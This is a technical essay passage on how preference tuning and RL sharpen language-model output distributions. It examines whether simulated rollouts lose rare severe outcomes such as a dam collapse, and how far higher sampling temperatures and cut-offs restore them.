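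Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, attribute the loss of diversity to how training approaches its target. They argue that reinforcement learning implicitly minimises KL(p ‖ p*), which lets a model settle on some of the target's likely regions and neglect others. GX-Chen and colleagues dispute this kind of argument. They say that a sufficiently flexible model can match the whole target, so the choice of divergence need not cause any loss.

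One of their experiments suggests that the approach matters too. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to answer with either 1 or 2 at random, and rewarded both answers equally. Across a range of β values, all but one run ended with the model giving only one answer. Most of these runs settled on 1, which the original model favoured. But under the formula, the odds between equally rewarded answers don't change, so it can't explain why any run settled on 2.

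Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, describe a feedback loop that could explain it. They analyse training that maximises the average reward alone. The log-odds between two outcomes i and j then change at the rate

p(i) × a(i) − p(j) × a(j)

where a is an outcome's reward minus the current average. Training can only reinforce an outcome when the model samples it, so of two equally good outcomes the likelier one gets the larger push, which makes it likelier still. If "no notable effect" and "collapse" were equally good, the first would start with 900 times the push of the second. When two outcomes start almost level, chance decides which one pulls ahead.

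The loop only runs if some answers are worse than others, such as garbled text, and pull the average reward down. If all outcomes have exactly the same reward, every a is zero and the probabilities don't change, so Sinha and colleagues go too far for that case when they conclude that collapse onto a few outcomes is inevitable under this objective. A KL penalty also changes the objective, and at the new optimum, equally good outcomes have the same odds relative to each other as in the reference model. Sinha and colleagues reply that the penalty only opposes the loop and needs careful tuning, which may well be true of real training runs that stop before they reach the optimum.

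They illustrate the loop with a grid in which 35 routes lead to one goal and 7 lead to another, and both goals give the same reward. They trained with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm that scores each sample against others for the same prompt. Samples reached both goals early in training, but by the end nearly all of them went to the goal with 35 routes. The extra routes gave that goal an advantage by making it more likely from the start, whereas m²/k compares outcomes that start with the same total probability.

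Both groups propose corrections. GX-Chen and colleagues raise the rewards of good but unlikely answers until all answers above a quality threshold have the same target probability. With this change, many runs of the experiment with 1 and 2 gave the two answers about equally often. Applied to rollouts, this correction would equalise the probabilities of texts, not of outcomes, so an outcome's probability would depend on how many texts express it.

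Sinha and colleagues divide each reward by the outcome's share of the current group of samples. On three sets of puzzles with several valid solutions each, a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way found 44%, 90% and 61% of the solutions, compared with 16%, 32% and 9.5% after ordinary GRPO. But the correction can reinforce only outcomes that appear in the group. Even the largest group they tried, 64 samples, has a 6% chance of including a one-in-a-thousand outcome.

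### What the calculation assumes

The dam table describes the optimum, and actual training may stop short of it or go past it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes PPO as only an approximate optimiser of this objective. Training also does not always cause a large loss of diversity. In another experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues, a 1.7-billion-parameter chat model gave 4.0 distinct answers out of ten before training with standard methods against a reward model, and 3.9 to 4.0 afterwards.

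β may also vary during training. According to RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, the first system to apply RLHF to language models set a target for the KL divergence and adjusted β to reach it. A limit of this kind would not necessarily keep the collapses, because the whole change in outcomes from the base model to γ = 2 amounts to a divergence of only 0.07.

The derivation also assumes that the reference model is the base model. In practice, the reference model has usually gone through supervised fine-tuning, which may already have made a collapse more or less likely. The familiarity bonus would then multiply the fine-tuned model's probabilities by the base model's probabilities raised to the power α/β.

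The least certain assumption is that the real reward is flat, meaning raters judge a good account of a collapse to be as good as an equally plausible account of nothing happening. We can't determine from the formula alone whether they prefer one to the other. The loss is greater than in the table if they like the account of a collapse less, but if they find it more informative, the extra reward could cancel the sharpening. With γ = 2, the account of a collapse needs a reward advantage of β × ln 900, or 6.8β, to restore the original odds between a collapse and no notable effect. At β = 0.1, that corresponds to 66% of raters preferring the account of the collapse.

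### Why a probability above zero is not enough

Since exp(R(y)/β) is always positive, p* gives some probability to every answer the reference model could produce. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves this and concludes that the KL penalty prevents mode collapse. GX-Chen and colleagues start from the same formula and conclude that the objective leads to mode collapse. The two conclusions are compatible because the proof only rules out probabilities of exactly zero, while GX-Chen and colleagues are concerned with how small the probabilities become.

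With the base model's probabilities, a thousand rollouts have a 63% chance of including at least one dam collapse. With γ = 2, the chance falls to 0.12%, and drawing ten thousand rollouts raises it only to 1.2%. A method that reverses the sharpening could use the remaining probability, which is one reason to try a higher temperature. But at ordinary settings, a few thousand rollouts from the sharpened model would almost always look the same as rollouts from a model that could not produce a collapse.

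## Whether simulated consequences lose their rare severe outcomes

The dam table with squared probabilities rests on an assumed exponent. To conclude that real simulations leave out rare disasters, we have to accept four premises:

1. Tuned models give narrower answers than their base models.
2. They also do so when they describe the consequences of an action.
3. The outcomes that disappear include the rare severe ones.
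4. Even a large number of rollouts will therefore miss these outcomes.

There is good evidence that preference tuning narrows models' answers, although the amount varies a lot between models. There is less evidence for the other premises, mainly because researchers have rarely had a base model and its tuned version simulate the same consequences.

### Narrower answers

Most studies of diversity have no reference distribution, but *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) supplies one by asking models to sample from a stated distribution. It measures error by total variation distance, from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The tuned models were farther from the target than their base models, by an average of 0.15 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.26 for Mistral 7B and 0.34 for Qwen2.5 7B. The base models weren't reliable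 either, and all three failed on both targets with five options. Public descriptions of Mistral 7B's training mention supervised fine-tuning but no RLHF, which is further evidence that preference tuning is not the only cause.

Tuning can narrow a model's answers without making its knowledge worse. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) tests models' knowledge of real-world distributions. All the models did poorly, but in every family the tuned model did at least as well as the base model. A tuned model might therefore give a sensible failure rate for dams when asked, yet almost never write a rollout in which a dam fails.

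### From short answers to rollouts

In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) compared the base and tuned versions of the open model Qwen3-14B on 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. Each version answered each question ten times at temperature 1. Liu put two answers in the same cluster if they shared at least 40% of their two-character sequences. The ten answers to a question formed an average of 9.26 clusters for the base model and 3.58 for the tuned model. For 28.5% of the questions, all ten of the tuned model's answers formed one cluster.

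Other tuned models repeated themselves much less.

| Model | Average clusters (out of 10) | Questions with a single cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, base | 9.26 | 1.0% |
| Qwen3-14B, tuned | 3.58 | 28.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, tuned | 7.27 | 5.5% |
| Mistral 7B, tuned | 7.87 | 1.0% |
| Zephyr 7B, tuned with DPO | 8.01 | 4.0% |
| Tulu 3 8B, tuned | 9.31 | 0.5% |

Tulu 3's base model averaged 9.46 clusters, and the difference of 0.15 could easily be due to chance. So how much a search loses may depend mostly on which model it uses.

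TruthfulQA answers are also very different from rollouts. A few questions concern consequences, such as what happens if you eat watermelon seeds, and all ten answers to that question were that the seeds pass through harmlessly. But Liu limited answers to 40 tokens. In a test with 50 questions, when the limit rose to 200 tokens, the tuned Qwen's average rose from 3.0 clusters to 8.3, and the share of questions with a single cluster fell from 32% to 8%. Longer texts nearly always differ in wording, so this measure would count most pairs of long rollouts as different even if the dam holds in both.

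Liu also clustered answers by embedding similarity, which should reflect meaning better. By this measure, 79% of the 790 TruthfulQA questions had a single cluster, compared with 40% by wording. But the embedding result is hard to trust. Two embedding models both produced single clusters for most questions, but their cluster counts for individual questions were almost uncorrelated (0.03). Liu takes this as a sign of robustness, but it could equally mean that at least one of the models does not reliably identify which questions get only one answer. Even on questions with a supposed single cluster, only 19% of answer pairs implied each other, according to a classifier.

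Tuning could also remove more severe outcomes from rollouts than from short answers, because a severe outcome often requires several unlikely events in a row. Suppose a dam collapses only after a missed crack, an unusually wet winter and a late warning, each with probability 0.1, so the probability of a collapse is 0.001. If tuning halves each of the three probabilities, a collapse becomes eight times less likely, and it takes about 24,000 rollouts instead of 3,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing one. Nobody seems to have measured whether the loss of diversity compounds across events in this way.

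### Why agreement between rollouts is weak evidence

Ten rollouts that all end with the dam intact are too few to conclude that the dam is safe. Even with a perfect model, an outcome with a probability as high as 26% could plausibly be absent from all ten.

Tuning makes unanimous rollouts even weaker evidence that an outcome is certain, because it makes rollouts agree more often when the outcome is uncertain. Suppose that half of the actions a city is considering have only one possible outcome, and that the other half have a second outcome with probability 0.2. A model that samples with the correct probabilities will give the same outcome in all ten rollouts for 11% of the uncertain actions, so about 90% of the actions with unanimous rollouts have only one possible outcome. If tuning squares and renormalizes the probabilities, the second outcome's probability falls to 5.9%, and all ten rollouts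 agree for 55% of the uncertain actions. The share of actions with unanimous rollouts that have only one possible outcome then falls to about 65%.

Liu used AUROC to test how well disagreement among samples identifies wrong answers. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. For the 40% of questions with a single cluster, it was exactly 0.5, or chance level, because these questions all get an uncertainty score of zero, whether the repeated answer is right or wrong. On the other questions, disagreement was only slightly informative, with an AUROC of 0.57. On the single-cluster questions, the model's next-token probabilities did a little better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.60.

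### Simulated people and survey answers

There is more evidence about variety in simulations of people than in simulations of physical events such as dam failures, because researchers can compare simulated people with real ones. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 studies that simulate people with language models. Fourteen compared their results with human data, but only nine of those checked the variance, and seven of the nine found less variance than among people. In one study, players had to guess two thirds of the average guess. GPT-4 favoured 33, 50 and 66, as people do, but chose other numbers much less often than people did.

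Wu and colleagues attribute this to pretraining, which they say rewards mainstream expressions and suppresses marginal ones, so that the model acts as an "average persona". This explanation is doubtful as it stands, because pretraining heavily penalises a model for leaving out things that people write. The review doesn't separate base models from tuned ones, so it can't show which stage of training is responsible.

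Some loss of variance is not specific to language models. Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, gave three language models Taiwanese survey respondents' answers to 28 questions and had them predict the same respondents' answers to 14 others. The predictions' standard deviation was 0.67 to 0.85 times that of the real answers. For a random forest, a statistical method trained on other respondents, the ratio was 0.72. The comparison may favour the language models, because their prompts also included how the whole population had answered.

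The reason is that best guesses vary less than the things they predict. If Y is the answer and X is what the predictor knows about the respondent, then

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | X]) + E[Var(Y | X)]

The first term is the variance of the best guesses, and the second is the average variance that remains around them. If X explains half of the variance, the best guesses have only √0.5 ≈ 0.71 times the real standard deviation. Random draws from the correct distribution of Y given X would restore the second term.

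This is a good objection to studies that ask for one prediction per person and then blame language models for the missing variance. It is weaker for repeated rollouts, which are supposed to be random draws with the full variance. But a tuned model may respond to every rollout request with something close to its best guess, in which case even a thousand rollouts would contain no rare outcomes.

Ku and colleagues also tested whether safety training causes the loss. They suppressed refusals by removing a direction in the models' internal activity associated with refusing. The ratio rose from 0.85 to 0.90 for gpt-oss, but fell from 0.84 to 0.76 for Qwen3.5 and from 0.67 to 0.45 for Gemma 3. So training a model to refuse doesn't always narrow its answers. But the procedure doesn't turn a tuned model back into a base model, so the test doesn't show what effect the rest of post-training has.

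### Worlds with several actors

*From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to simulating consequences. Its models predict what happens after an agent acts in a world where others act too. The two tests use Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players move armies at the same time, and Polymarket, a market for bets on future events.

Errors accumulated quickly when models had to build on their own predictions. In Diplomacy, with only one player's orders given, the models scored about 86 out of 100 at the fifth step when they saw the true board before each prediction, and between 53 and 55 when they saw only the board they had predicted.

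Simulating events step by step does not always give a better forecast. For Polymarket, Ni and colleagues compared hour-by-hour rollouts with a direct forecast of whether the price would rise, fall or stay the same over 24 hours. With only the agent's own trades given, direct forecasts were more accurate for two Qwen3 models fine-tuned on market records (59% for both, against 56% and 57%). Rollouts were more accurate for two GPT-6 models without such fine-tuning (57% against 43% for GPT-6-Luna, and 54.0% against 53.4% for GPT-6-Sol). The rollouts had an advantage because they received the real trading activity every hour.

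Two of the errors would hide bad outcomes. The models without fine-tuning overestimated the probability that the price would stay the same, especially over longer periods. In the dam example, this would mean too many rollouts with no notable effect. In Diplomacy, when the models had only the agent's own orders, most of them overestimated how often the agent's plans would succeed. But the models sometimes overestimated change. When different orders would have led to the same board, they predicted a difference in 40% to 60% of cases.

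Fine-tuning can correct at least one of these errors. A small Qwen3 model trained on several time horizons predicted unchanged prices about as often as they occurred. But the study mainly measures accuracy and doesn't compare base and tuned versions of a model, so it doesn't show whether tuning removes rare outcomes.

### Where the severity of a stress scenario comes from

Banks and regulators use stress tests to find out how a portfolio would fare in a severe recession. Soleimani (2026), in *LLM-Generated Counterfactual Stress Scenarios for Portfolio Risk Simulation via Hybrid Prompt-RAG Pipeline*, used language models to write the scenarios. For each of the G7 countries, a model wrote severe but coherent scenarios with figures for growth, inflation and interest rates, plus an explanation. Each run used 30 prompt templates, each with its own crisis story, with and without recent news and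 with and without retrieved data on similar countries, for a total of 840 scenarios. Two runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna and one with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct produced 2,420 scenarios that passed automatic plausibility checks.

Each template also included a suggested range for how far growth would fall short of the IMF's projection. GPT-5.6-luna mostly returned a number near the middle of that range, despite an instruction in the prompt not to do so. Soleimani ran the templates again without the ranges to see what the model would do.

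| GPT-5.6-luna | With suggested ranges | Without ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios accepted | 838 | 840 |
| Average growth shortfall (percentage points) | 3.85 | 2.20 |
| Standard deviation | 1.48 | 0.63 |

Without the ranges, recessions were about 1.6 points milder and varied less than half as much. Although every prompt asked for a severe scenario, the average shortfall was smaller than Soleimani's fixed 3-point benchmark for a crisis like that of 2008–09.

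The loss was greatest among the most severe scenarios. With the ranges, 142 scenarios were in the "systemic" tier, with an average shortfall of 6.32 points. Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a given mean and standard deviation, implies that at most 19 of the 840 scenarios without ranges were that severe, and the true number may well be zero.

Without the ranges, the model labelled 95% of its scenarios "severe" and none "contained". A classifier's rating of how severe the explanations sounded was uncorrelated with the growth figures. Someone who read only the explanations could easily conclude, wrongly, that the set covered serious crises.

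Repeating the same prompts added little variety. In the second GPT run, 54% of the growth figures were identical to those in the first, and the average difference was less than 0.2 points. Changing the prompt had a much larger effect. The ten scenarios with the largest portfolio losses in the first run all came from one template about a currency and funding crisis spreading from emerging markets. Soleimani points out that omitting that template would have removed the whole extreme tail.

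Llama's scenarios varied four to seven times as much as GPT's within each severity tier. But in 90% of Llama's scenarios, the stated change contradicted the stated level, so part of this variety probably came from arithmetic errors.

These results show that a tuned model can write mild, similar recessions when asked for severe ones, but they don't show that tuning is the cause. Both models Soleimani tested were instruction-tuned, and a base model might write equally mild recessions, perhaps because most published forecasts describe mild ones. The prompts also asked for severe scenarios, not random draws from possible futures, so the figures don't measure the probability the models assign to a deep recession.

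### Whether the missing outcomes are the severe ones

Sharpening favours whatever is already most likely, which may be the disaster. A prompt about a city that halves its dam inspections reads like the opening of a disaster story, so a base model might end 60% of its rollouts in collapse. Squaring the probabilities would raise that share to 69%. The search would find a collapse quickly, but the rollouts would overstate the real risk even more. Sharpening hides severe outcomes only if the base model already considered them unlikely, or if tuning also makes them less likely because they are unpleasant.

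Some evidence suggests that tuning favours pleasant text. Bian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion*, simulated group chats with eight language models and found that the chats were more positive and repetitive than human conversations. They also found that two widely used preference datasets favour positive and repetitive replies, which suggests that preference tuning contributes to both tendencies. Topics from the first few turns dominated the rest of the simulated chats more than they do among people. If the same happens in rollouts, one that opens calmly may tend to stay calm.

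*LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) argues that making a model friendly may make it a worse simulator, because the people it simulates become unrealistically agreeable. This could also make simulated disasters rarer, since many disasters require someone to ignore a warning or hide a mistake, and people will do so less often in a simulation where everyone is conscientious.

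But some outcomes may be rare in a model's output even before tuning, because people seldom write about them. Farm workers and people in elementary occupations make up about 40% of the world's workforce, but at most 6.4% of the roles that Bian and colleagues' models generated. These occupations account for only 1.7% of occupation mentions in a large collection of books. Disasters, by contrast, are probably overrepresented in text.

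Safety tuning could also make severe outcomes more common in a model's output. Developers train models to warn users about danger, so a tuned model asked about the risks of fewer inspections may mention a collapse more readily than a base model would. If a user only wants to learn which outcomes are possible, a warning in a list of risks is as useful as a rollout. The effect may depend on the question, since models are more likely to give warnings when asked "what could go wrong?" than when asked "what happens next?", which calls for the most likely story. No published study appears to have tested this.

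The closest thing to a test of coverage is *Towards Leveraging News Media to Support Impact Assessment of AI Technologies* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2024), which collected harms of AI from news sites in 30 countries and sorted them into ten categories. Several models then generated harms for 514 descriptions of AI systems. None of GPT-4's harms fell into the category "autonomous system safety", which made up 1.16% of the harms in the news test set. If GPT-4 had generated one harm per description, and harms in this category at the news rate, it would have produced none in the category about 0.25% of the time, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

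For a version of Mistral 7B fine-tuned on the news articles, the share was 2.99%. That model had learned from the same collection of news that supplied the test set, so the comparison can't separate the effect of lighter tuning from the effect of reading the right articles. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Supporting Anticipatory Impact Assessment* (2024), an earlier paper on the same work, explains that models that complete text were fine-tuned because there was no instruction dataset about the negative effects of AI. A category that makes up 1% of news reports also isn't necessarily rare or severe in the world.

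No published study appears to compare how often a base model and its tuned version include rare severe outcomes when they simulate consequences. The nearest comparisons, from wargames, concern the actions models choose, not the consequences they predict. The claim that tuning removes disasters from rollouts is therefore a plausible but unconfirmed inference from other findings.

### Whether many rollouts would miss them

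If the first three premises are true, whether a large search fails depends on how much probability remains after tuning. If tuning makes a collapse three times less likely, the chance of seeing at least one in a thousand rollouts falls from 63% to 28%. If tuning makes a collapse ten times less likely, the chance falls to about 10%. A few thousand more rollouts, which may be feasible, could make up for a modest loss but not for an 818-fold loss like the one in the squared dam table.

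These figures assume that every rollout uses the same prompt. In Soleimani's results, different crisis stories changed the outcome far more than repeated draws did, which suggests that using one prompt for all thousand rollouts is a poor choice. Suppose that tuning has cut the probability of collapse to 0.0001 under an ordinary prompt, but that one of 30 different prompts raises it to 0.05, for example by mentioning a wet winter. If the thousand rollouts are divided equally among the prompts, that prompt gets 33 of them, with an 82% chance of at least one collapse. So a search can find a rare outcome even if the first three premises are true, as long as someone thinks of the right prompt. The share of collapses still wouldn't estimate the risk, because it would depend on which prompts were chosen.

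## What raising the temperature restores and what it does not

Tuning leaves a rare outcome with at least a tiny probability, and raising the sampling temperature can increase that probability without retraining the model. If the model gives token x the probability p(x), sampling at temperature T draws it with probability

p_T(x) = p(x)^(1/T) / Σ p(x′)^(1/T)

where the sum runs over every token x′ in the vocabulary. A temperature of 1 changes nothing, lower temperatures sharpen the distribution, and higher ones flatten it. A token that is 100 times as likely as another at temperature 1 is only 10 times as likely at temperature 2.

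### The best case

Suppose tuning raised each outcome's probability to the power γ, as a bias toward familiar text could, and we could apply the temperature to whole outcomes. A temperature of γ would then undo the tuning exactly, because (p^γ)^(1/γ) = p. In the dam example with γ = 2, a temperature of 2 would bring the probability of a collapse from 0.0000012 back to 0.001, and the search would again need about 3,000 rollouts instead of 2.45 million.

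Raising the temperature would only partly remove a penalty that came from the reward. Suppose raters also disliked stories about collapses, which made collapses another ten times less likely relative to the other outcomes. A temperature of 2 takes the square root of that factor too, so collapses would still be about three times too rare, and finding one would take about 9,500 rollouts.

Since γ is unknown for rollouts, a user may choose too high a temperature. If tuning had changed nothing, a temperature of 2 on whole outcomes would raise the probability of a collapse from 0.1% to 2.3%. This would help a search but make any risk estimate 23 times too high. The right correction also differs between models. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* used survey experiments to compare how often two answers from the same instruction-tuned model matched with how often two people's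 answers did. The model's answers typically matched 1.6 to 2.9 times as often for three of the models, but only 0.99 to 1.10 times as often for Qwen3.5-2B.

### Whole texts and single tokens

Ordinary sampling software applies the temperature formula to one token at a time, because flattening the distribution over whole texts or outcomes would require a sum over every text the model could write. The two methods can give very different results.

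Suppose opening A has probability 0.9 and leads to ten equally likely endings, while opening B has probability 0.1 and leads to only one. Each text that starts with A has probability 0.09. Applying temperature 2 to whole texts gives A a weight of 10 × √0.09 = 3 and B a weight of √0.1 = 0.316, so B's probability falls slightly, from 0.1 to 0.095. Applying it to each token gives A a weight of √0.9 = 0.949 and B a weight of √0.1 = 0.316, so B's probability rises to 0.25. *Reasoning with Sampling* explains the same difference for sharpening. The whole-text method raises each ending's probability to a power and then adds the results, while the token method adds the probabilities first and then raises the sum to that power.

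As a result, temperature 2 doesn't restore the original probabilities even if tuning exactly squared the probability of every text. The table shows what happens to B in this example and in a second example where B has the ten endings and A has one.

| Endings | Base model | After squaring whole texts | After sampling each token at temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A has ten, B has one | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
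| A has one, B has ten | 0.10 | 0.0012 | 0.034 |

If B is a disaster that can happen in many ways, raising the temperature restores only about a third of its probability in the base model. If people always describe the disaster in the same words, raising the temperature makes it more than twice as likely as in the base model.

*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) proves that the size of the discrepancy depends on how widely the continuations of each token spread out. *The Optimal Decoder is Tilted Temperature* (2026) adds that the two methods nearly agree when this spread is similar for all the candidate tokens. According to *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026), they agree exactly on the last token because nothing follows it. The effect of temperature on a word that decides the outcome is therefore more predictable when the word comes near the end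 of a rollout than when it comes near the beginning.

Flattening each token's distribution can also make it easier to sample a disaster that needs several unlikely events. In the earlier example, a collapse requires three such events, and tuning halves the probability of each from 0.1 to 0.05. If a single word decides each event, a temperature of 1.34 restores all three probabilities to 0.1, which makes the collapse eight times as likely.

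### Errors accumulate over a long text

Higher temperatures also make nonsensical tokens more likely. If each token has a 0.5% chance of being nonsensical, only about 8% (0.995^500) of 500-token rollouts contain none. Some rollouts recover from a nonsensical token, but others turn into gibberish.

The chance of sampling a bad token can rise quickly with temperature because a vocabulary contains so many of them. Suppose that at every step, ten sensible tokens are equally likely and 100,000 bad tokens share a total probability of 0.01%.

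| Temperature | Chance of a bad token | 50-token rollouts with none | 500-token rollouts with none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 99.5% | 95% |
| 1.2 | 0.2% | 90% | 34% |
| 1.3 | 0.7% | 70% | 3% |
| 1.5 | 4.4% | 10% | almost none |
| 2 | 50% | almost none | almost none |

Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined single steps of story generation with a Qwen3.5 model in *Sampling More, Getting Less*. They tried tokens far down the model's ranking, let the model finish each text, and had another model judge whether the result made sense. A few tokens had most of the probability, and the long tail below them mixed valid tokens with invalid ones, so raising the temperature makes both kinds more likely.

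Banayeeanzade and colleagues also asked Olmo-3-7B-Instruct for sequences of two, three or four random digits. There are few enough valid answers that the researchers could calculate the probability of each one at every temperature. Higher temperatures spread probability over more of the valid sequences but also moved more of it to invalid output, and this trade-off got worse with longer sequences.

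A related limit has been proved for distributions whose probabilities fall geometrically from one token to the next. If almost all outputs must be valid, temperature sampling effectively covers at most about half of the valid options at each point where the text can branch, so after ten such points it covers at most about one in a thousand valid outputs. The proof assumes that every valid output is equally desirable, which is reasonable for random digits but not for the outcomes of a dam inspection policy. The limit therefore doesn't rule out sampling a particular rare outcome.

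### Precision and recall at higher temperatures

Verine and colleagues studied whether a higher temperature improves recall or only makes samples more varied. They pair recall with precision, the share of a model's output that is possible under the reference distribution. If a text counted toward recall whenever the model could produce it at all, every language model would have a recall of 100%, because it gives every text some probability. They therefore use graded versions of both:

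precision = Σ min(λP(x), Q(x)), with a large λ

recall = Σ min(P(x), Q(x)/λ), with a small λ

Here P is the reference distribution, Q is the model's, and the sums run over all texts. A text counts fully toward recall if the model gives it at least λ times its reference probability.

They prove that at temperature t, precision is at most

S × exp(ZL/t)

and recall is at most this divided by λ. S is the share of all possible texts of L tokens that the reference distribution allows, and Z is the largest difference between the scores, or unnormalised log-probabilities, that the model gives two tokens at the same step. As t increases, the exponential approaches 1 and the limit on precision approaches S, which is tiny because most strings of tokens are gibberish.

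This theorem matters mainly at extreme temperatures. If 1% of tokens are acceptable at each step and Z is 18.4, as in the example with 100,000 bad tokens, the limit on precision drops below 100% only at temperatures above 4. An artificial case in the same paper is more useful for understanding moderate temperatures. In it, the model matches the reference at all but two positions. It gives some good tokens too little probability at one position and gives bad tokens a little probability at the other. Raising the temperature corrects the first error but worsens the second, so recall may rise at first but then falls below its level at temperature 1.

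In a test with a known reference distribution, a small model generated two-digit multiplication problems after training on data in which some digits were too rare. As temperature increased, recall rose and then dropped to zero. When larger models wrote stories or solved programming contest problems, recall improved little or not at all before it fell.

The measure of recall for programs needs some care. It is the share of problems solved in at least one of 100 attempts minus the share solved by a single attempt, so it can rise simply because single attempts get worse. A 1-billion-parameter OLMo model on MathQA-Python, a set of simple programming problems, shows this clearly:

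| Temperature | Solved by one attempt | Recall | Solved in 100 attempts (the sum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 37% | 79% |
| 1.6 | 20% | 47% | 67% |

Recall improved by ten percentage points by this measure, but a hundred attempts were less likely to contain a correct program. The last column is the relevant one for a search.

Verine and colleagues conclude that developers should train models for recall rather than rely on temperature. One of their training objectives raised the recall of the OLMo model's stories from 8.9% to 12.6% with almost no change in precision. However, most of the models they tested had not been preference-tuned. Raising the temperature helps more when preference tuning has sharpened a model, so the results may understate how much it would help such models.

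### Matching the entropy of the training data

A temperature that produces the right amount of variety may still produce the wrong kind. Wu and Farnia (2026) tested this in *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, using pretrained models with public training data. They took openings of three to five tokens from the data, had the models continue them for two to four tokens, and compared the continuations with the real ones. Their score is the effective number of different continuations, excluding variety that comes from the openings. With 20,000 samples, it was 339 for OLMo's training data and 297 for OLMo at temperature 1, so the model's output was less varied than its data even before preference tuning.

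A temperature of about 1.9 brought OLMo's score up to that of the data, but 7% of the continuations now fell outside the estimated range of real ones. The continuations were also less predictable to a separate language model than real text was, with an average negative log-likelihood of 4.94 compared with 4.68. If 7% of continuations go wrong within a few tokens, very few rollouts of several hundred tokens would stay coherent at that temperature.

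Wu and Farnia instead generate several continuations and give more weight to the underrepresented ones. This kept 98% of the weight within the range of real text, but the reweighted text was much more predictable than real text, with a negative log-likelihood of only 3.71. Reweighting didn't reproduce the training distribution either, and it can't add an outcome that none of the generated continuations contains.

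### Cut-offs for unlikely tokens

Sampling software can remove unlikely tokens before it draws the next token. Top-p, which the Olmo 3 experiments used, keeps the most likely tokens until their total probability reaches a chosen threshold. Top-k keeps a fixed number of the most likely tokens, and min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a chosen fraction of the most likely token's.

The difference between top-p and min-p grows with temperature. In the example with 100,000 bad tokens, these tokens together have half the total probability at temperature 2. Top-p with a p of 0.95 would keep 90% of them to reach 95% of the total. Min-p with a fraction of 0.05 would remove all of them, because each is 10,000 times less likely than a sensible token.

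Either cut-off can also remove the outcome being searched for. Top-p with a p of 0.95 did this in the earlier example, where a single word decides what happens to the dam. If the software applies the cut-off after the temperature, a collapse becomes possible again only at temperatures above about 2.8 with that top-p setting, about 2.3 with min-p at a fraction of 0.05, and about 1.5 with min-p at a fraction of 0.01. If the software applies the cut-off first, no temperature can bring back a removed word.

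Top-p sampling also lowered recall in a test by Verine and colleagues. For stories generated at temperature 1, recall fell from 8.6% to 5.8% at p = 0.9 and to 0.1% at p = 0.5.

Evidence on which cut-off works best is mixed. *Turning Up the Heat* (2024), which introduced min-p, tested it at temperatures from 1 to 3 and reported that human raters scored min-p stories higher than top-p stories for quality and diversity. *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (2025) re-examined the raters' written comments and found that more raters preferred basic sampling than preferred min-p. Banayeeanzade and colleagues compared the methods at their best settings, requiring at least 80% of outputs to be valid. The average diversity score was 0.25 with no cut-off or with top-p, 0.29 with min-p and 0.33 with top-k. It reached 0.40 when they restricted the first two steps to tokens already labelled valid. The ranking is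 uncertain because scores varied by more than 0.1 within each method, but the last result suggests that all the ordinary cut-offs discard some useful tokens.

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can choose its temperature and cut-offs, but some providers of hosted models have capped the temperature at 1 or fixed it for reasoning models. Users of hosted models therefore need to check the provider's current documentation before planning a search that depends on higher temperatures.

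### When a moderate increase helps

For a single question, the best temperature doesn't depend on how many rollouts we draw. Jeong (2026) explains in *When Does the Best Sampling Temperature Rise with the Budget?* that the chance of at least one success always rises with p, the chance of success in a single draw. We should therefore choose the temperature that makes each draw most likely to produce a usable rollout with the rare outcome.

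Jeong also derives when a higher temperature raises p. If the temperature applies to whole texts, and a text's score is its log-probability at temperature 1 (up to a constant), then

d(ln p)/dT = (average score of all texts − average score of wanted texts) / T²

where both averages are at the current temperature. Heating helps as long as the wanted rollouts are less probable texts than the average rollout. But as the temperature rises, the average text gets less probable too. Once most rollouts are gibberish, a coherent account of a dam collapse is more probable than the average, and further heating makes it rarer.

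We can estimate where this happens in the dam example. Suppose that tuning has cut the probability of a collapse to 0.0001, that a single word determines whether the dam collapses, and that bad tokens appear at the rates in the earlier table. The next table shows how many rollouts are needed for a 95% chance of getting at least one that has a collapse and no bad tokens.

| Temperature | Probability of the word for collapse | 50-token rollouts needed | 500-token rollouts needed |
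|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 30,100 | 31,500 |
| 1.2 | 0.00046 | 7,200 | 18,900 |
| 1.3 | 0.00084 | 5,100 | 118,000 |
| 1.5 | 0.0021 | 13,500 | about 10 trillion |

For short rollouts, a temperature of 1.3 cuts the sampling needed for the search to about a sixth. For long ones, a temperature of 1.2 cuts it by about 40%, but 1.3 requires much more sampling than no increase. The exact numbers depend on the invented tail, though shorter rollouts generally tolerate higher temperatures.

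Some models tolerate much higher temperatures than in this example. In *Don't Repeat Yourself*, Fithian, Skobelev and Han (2026) tested an instruction-tuned Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters on HumanEval+, a set of short programming problems. The share of problems with at least one correct program in a hundred attempts rose from 85% at temperature 0.8 to 91% at 2.6, then dropped steeply near 3.0. The average structural difference between correct programs also rose, from 0.07 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. Training the model on a series of deliberately different answers worked better still. At temperature 0.8, the trained model solved 96% of the problems, and the average difference was 0.26.

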